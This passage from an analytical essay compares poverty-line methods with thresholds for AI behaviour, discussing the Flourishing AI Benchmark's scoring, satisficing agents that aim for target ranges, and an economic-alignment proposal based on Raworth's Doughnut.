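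Errors matter most near the line. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) notes that a village just below the line gets nothing if the model places it just above, and proposes estimating a range for each village instead of a single figure. An agency could then send surveyors to the villages whose range includes the line.

### Minimum scores for chatbots

The Flourishing AI Benchmark tests how well language models support a good human life across seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues built it for the technology company Gloo and describe it in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). The first six dimensions come from work at Harvard by Tyler VanderWeele, who sees religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. Gloo's team added faith, citing research by the Barna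 Group.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a correct answer, and many of these questions come from existing exams and tests. The rest ask for advice, and other language models, prompted to act as experts, grade the answers. These models also grade an answer on other dimensions they rate as relevant, so advice about retirement savings may earn marks for relationships if it suggests talking to one's family.

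The researchers set the pass mark at 90 out of 100, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". None of the 28 models reached 90 on any dimension. OpenAI's o3, since replaced by newer models, had the highest overall score, 72. Its lowest score was 43, for faith. It answered 74% of the factual questions about religion correctly, but on other questions where a judge thought faith was relevant, it scored only 25 for how well its answers supported faith. Without the faith dimension, its overall score would have been 78.

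Hilliard and colleagues combine the seven scores with a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, so that a model's strengths don't mask a weakness. This penalises low scores less than one might expect. The ordinary average of o3's scores is 73, only a point above their geometric mean. A model that scored 100 on six dimensions and 50 on the seventh would get 90.6, above the pass mark. They also say that no model reaches 90 "across all dimensions", which is a much stricter test than a geometric mean of 90.

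One of the judges was an OpenAI model, and the researchers plan to check whether it favoured models from its own family. They tested each model only once, and acknowledge that their dimensions may not suit every culture. The benchmark also grades what a chatbot writes, which is at best indirect evidence of whether its users' lives improve.

### Agents that aim for enough

Other researchers want AI systems to stop at enough because, if a designer's measure of success is slightly wrong, a system that maximises it may score well in an extreme way that nobody wanted. Settling for a result that is good enough is called satisficing.

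*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to chatbots. A separate program scores each answer for qualities such as harmlessness. Nearly all answers above a certain score seemed harmless, so the method only tries to keep the score above that point. This resembles Doyal and Gough's search for the amount of housing beyond which health stops improving. But the evidence for the threshold came from harmlessness ratings by another language model, GPT-4.

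*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims for a target range instead of maximising a quantity. The range can cover several measures at once, as in an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, for at most €1 each. Whoever writes the instruction decides which trade-offs are acceptable, and the agent never combines the measures into one score.

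The agent works out which totals it can still reach after each possible action. Suppose its total should average between 48 and 52. It first picks an action for some other reason, perhaps because it is the least disruptive, but after that action it can only reach totals of 58 or more. It then finds another action after which it can only reach totals of 42 or less, and chooses between the two at random with equal probability. After the first action it aims for 58 to 62, and after the second for 38 to 42, so the average stays between 48 and 52.

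The guarantee therefore applies to the average. If the total were someone's income and they needed at least 48 to live on, the agent would leave them short about half the time. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions whose results vary less. They also show that a target can be a probability, such as at least a 90% chance of a good outcome. This kind of target is closer to the lines based on vulnerability to poverty.

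A floor alone does not rule out maximising, since an agent told to reach at least 48 can still aim for 1,000. In Dima and colleagues' method, the target range can narrow as the agent acts, so an agent that starts with only a floor may end up with a ceiling. So far, their proof that the method works covers only settings where the agent knows the probability of every outcome and never returns to an earlier state.

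In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply sufficiency to the whole economy in which companies build AI. They argue that a system developed in an economy that pursues endless growth is likely to pursue growth too, to people's detriment. They want AI to help meet several thresholds at once, where exceeding one can't make up for missing another. As a guide, they use the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram in which the inner ring marks unmet human needs and the outer ring marks environmental limits. They propose that communities decide together what is "enough".

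They find it harder to imagine disaster from an AI told to get everyone into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise output. That is plausible, partly because the Doughnut has an upper limit, but they do not describe how to train such a system. An AI told to eliminate shortfalls at any cost could be as extreme as one told to maximise growth. They also report the opposing view of "effective accelerationists", who want unconstrained technological development and hold that human needs and wants are infinite. If that were true, no threshold could define "enough". Casal's point about food answers this well for needs, but wants may well have no limit.

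### What the poverty cases imply

None of these researchers compares a floor for AI behaviour with the ways governments define poverty, so the lessons here are inferences.

The Minimum Income Standard offers a better way to set a minimum than the benchmark's pass mark of 90. Its groups must justify what they include, and they can notice when a standard no longer fits people's circumstances, as they did over social housing in 2026. A developer could ask several such groups what a chatbot should do, at the least, for someone who asks for help with debt, and see whether they agree.

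Sri Lanka's poverty maps show why a developer should test the measure as well as the model. Algama and colleagues found that their asset index missed eight of the 25 poorest districts only because they had separate consumption estimates. A wellbeing benchmark would need a similar check, such as following people who use a chatbot for several months and comparing them with people who don't.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index is stricter than a geometric mean about letting strength in one area offset weakness in another. Because it uses two cut-offs, a family's excellent schooling cannot cancel out its hunger. If o3 had to score at least 60 on every dimension, it would fail only on faith. If the minimum were 70, it would also fail on happiness and meaning. A user would learn more from a report of those failures than from an overall score of 72.

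Updating a threshold can make old and new results hard to compare, as happened when the World Bank changed prices, national lines and surveys together in its 2025 revision. Gloo's team plans to rebalance its benchmark's questions, and a model's score could then rise without the model improving. The Bank still publishes its older series, and a benchmark could similarly score new models on both the old and new questions.

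In Indonesia, officials corrected errors in the social assistance system without giving people a good way to object. *Who gets help and why* (McCarthy, 2026) describes media reports in September 2025 that 45% of recipients may have been wrongly selected. Officials began checking 12 million recipients and removed 1.9 million, which set off protests, especially among people who believed that the system had made a mistake. A family that fails a proxy means test can point out that its motorcycle no longer works. The phone model in Bangladesh used 1,578 measures of how people used their phones, and hardly anyone could say which of them was wrong. A programme that relies on such a model would need to let people appeal with evidence about how they live, and keep paying them until someone has reviewed it.
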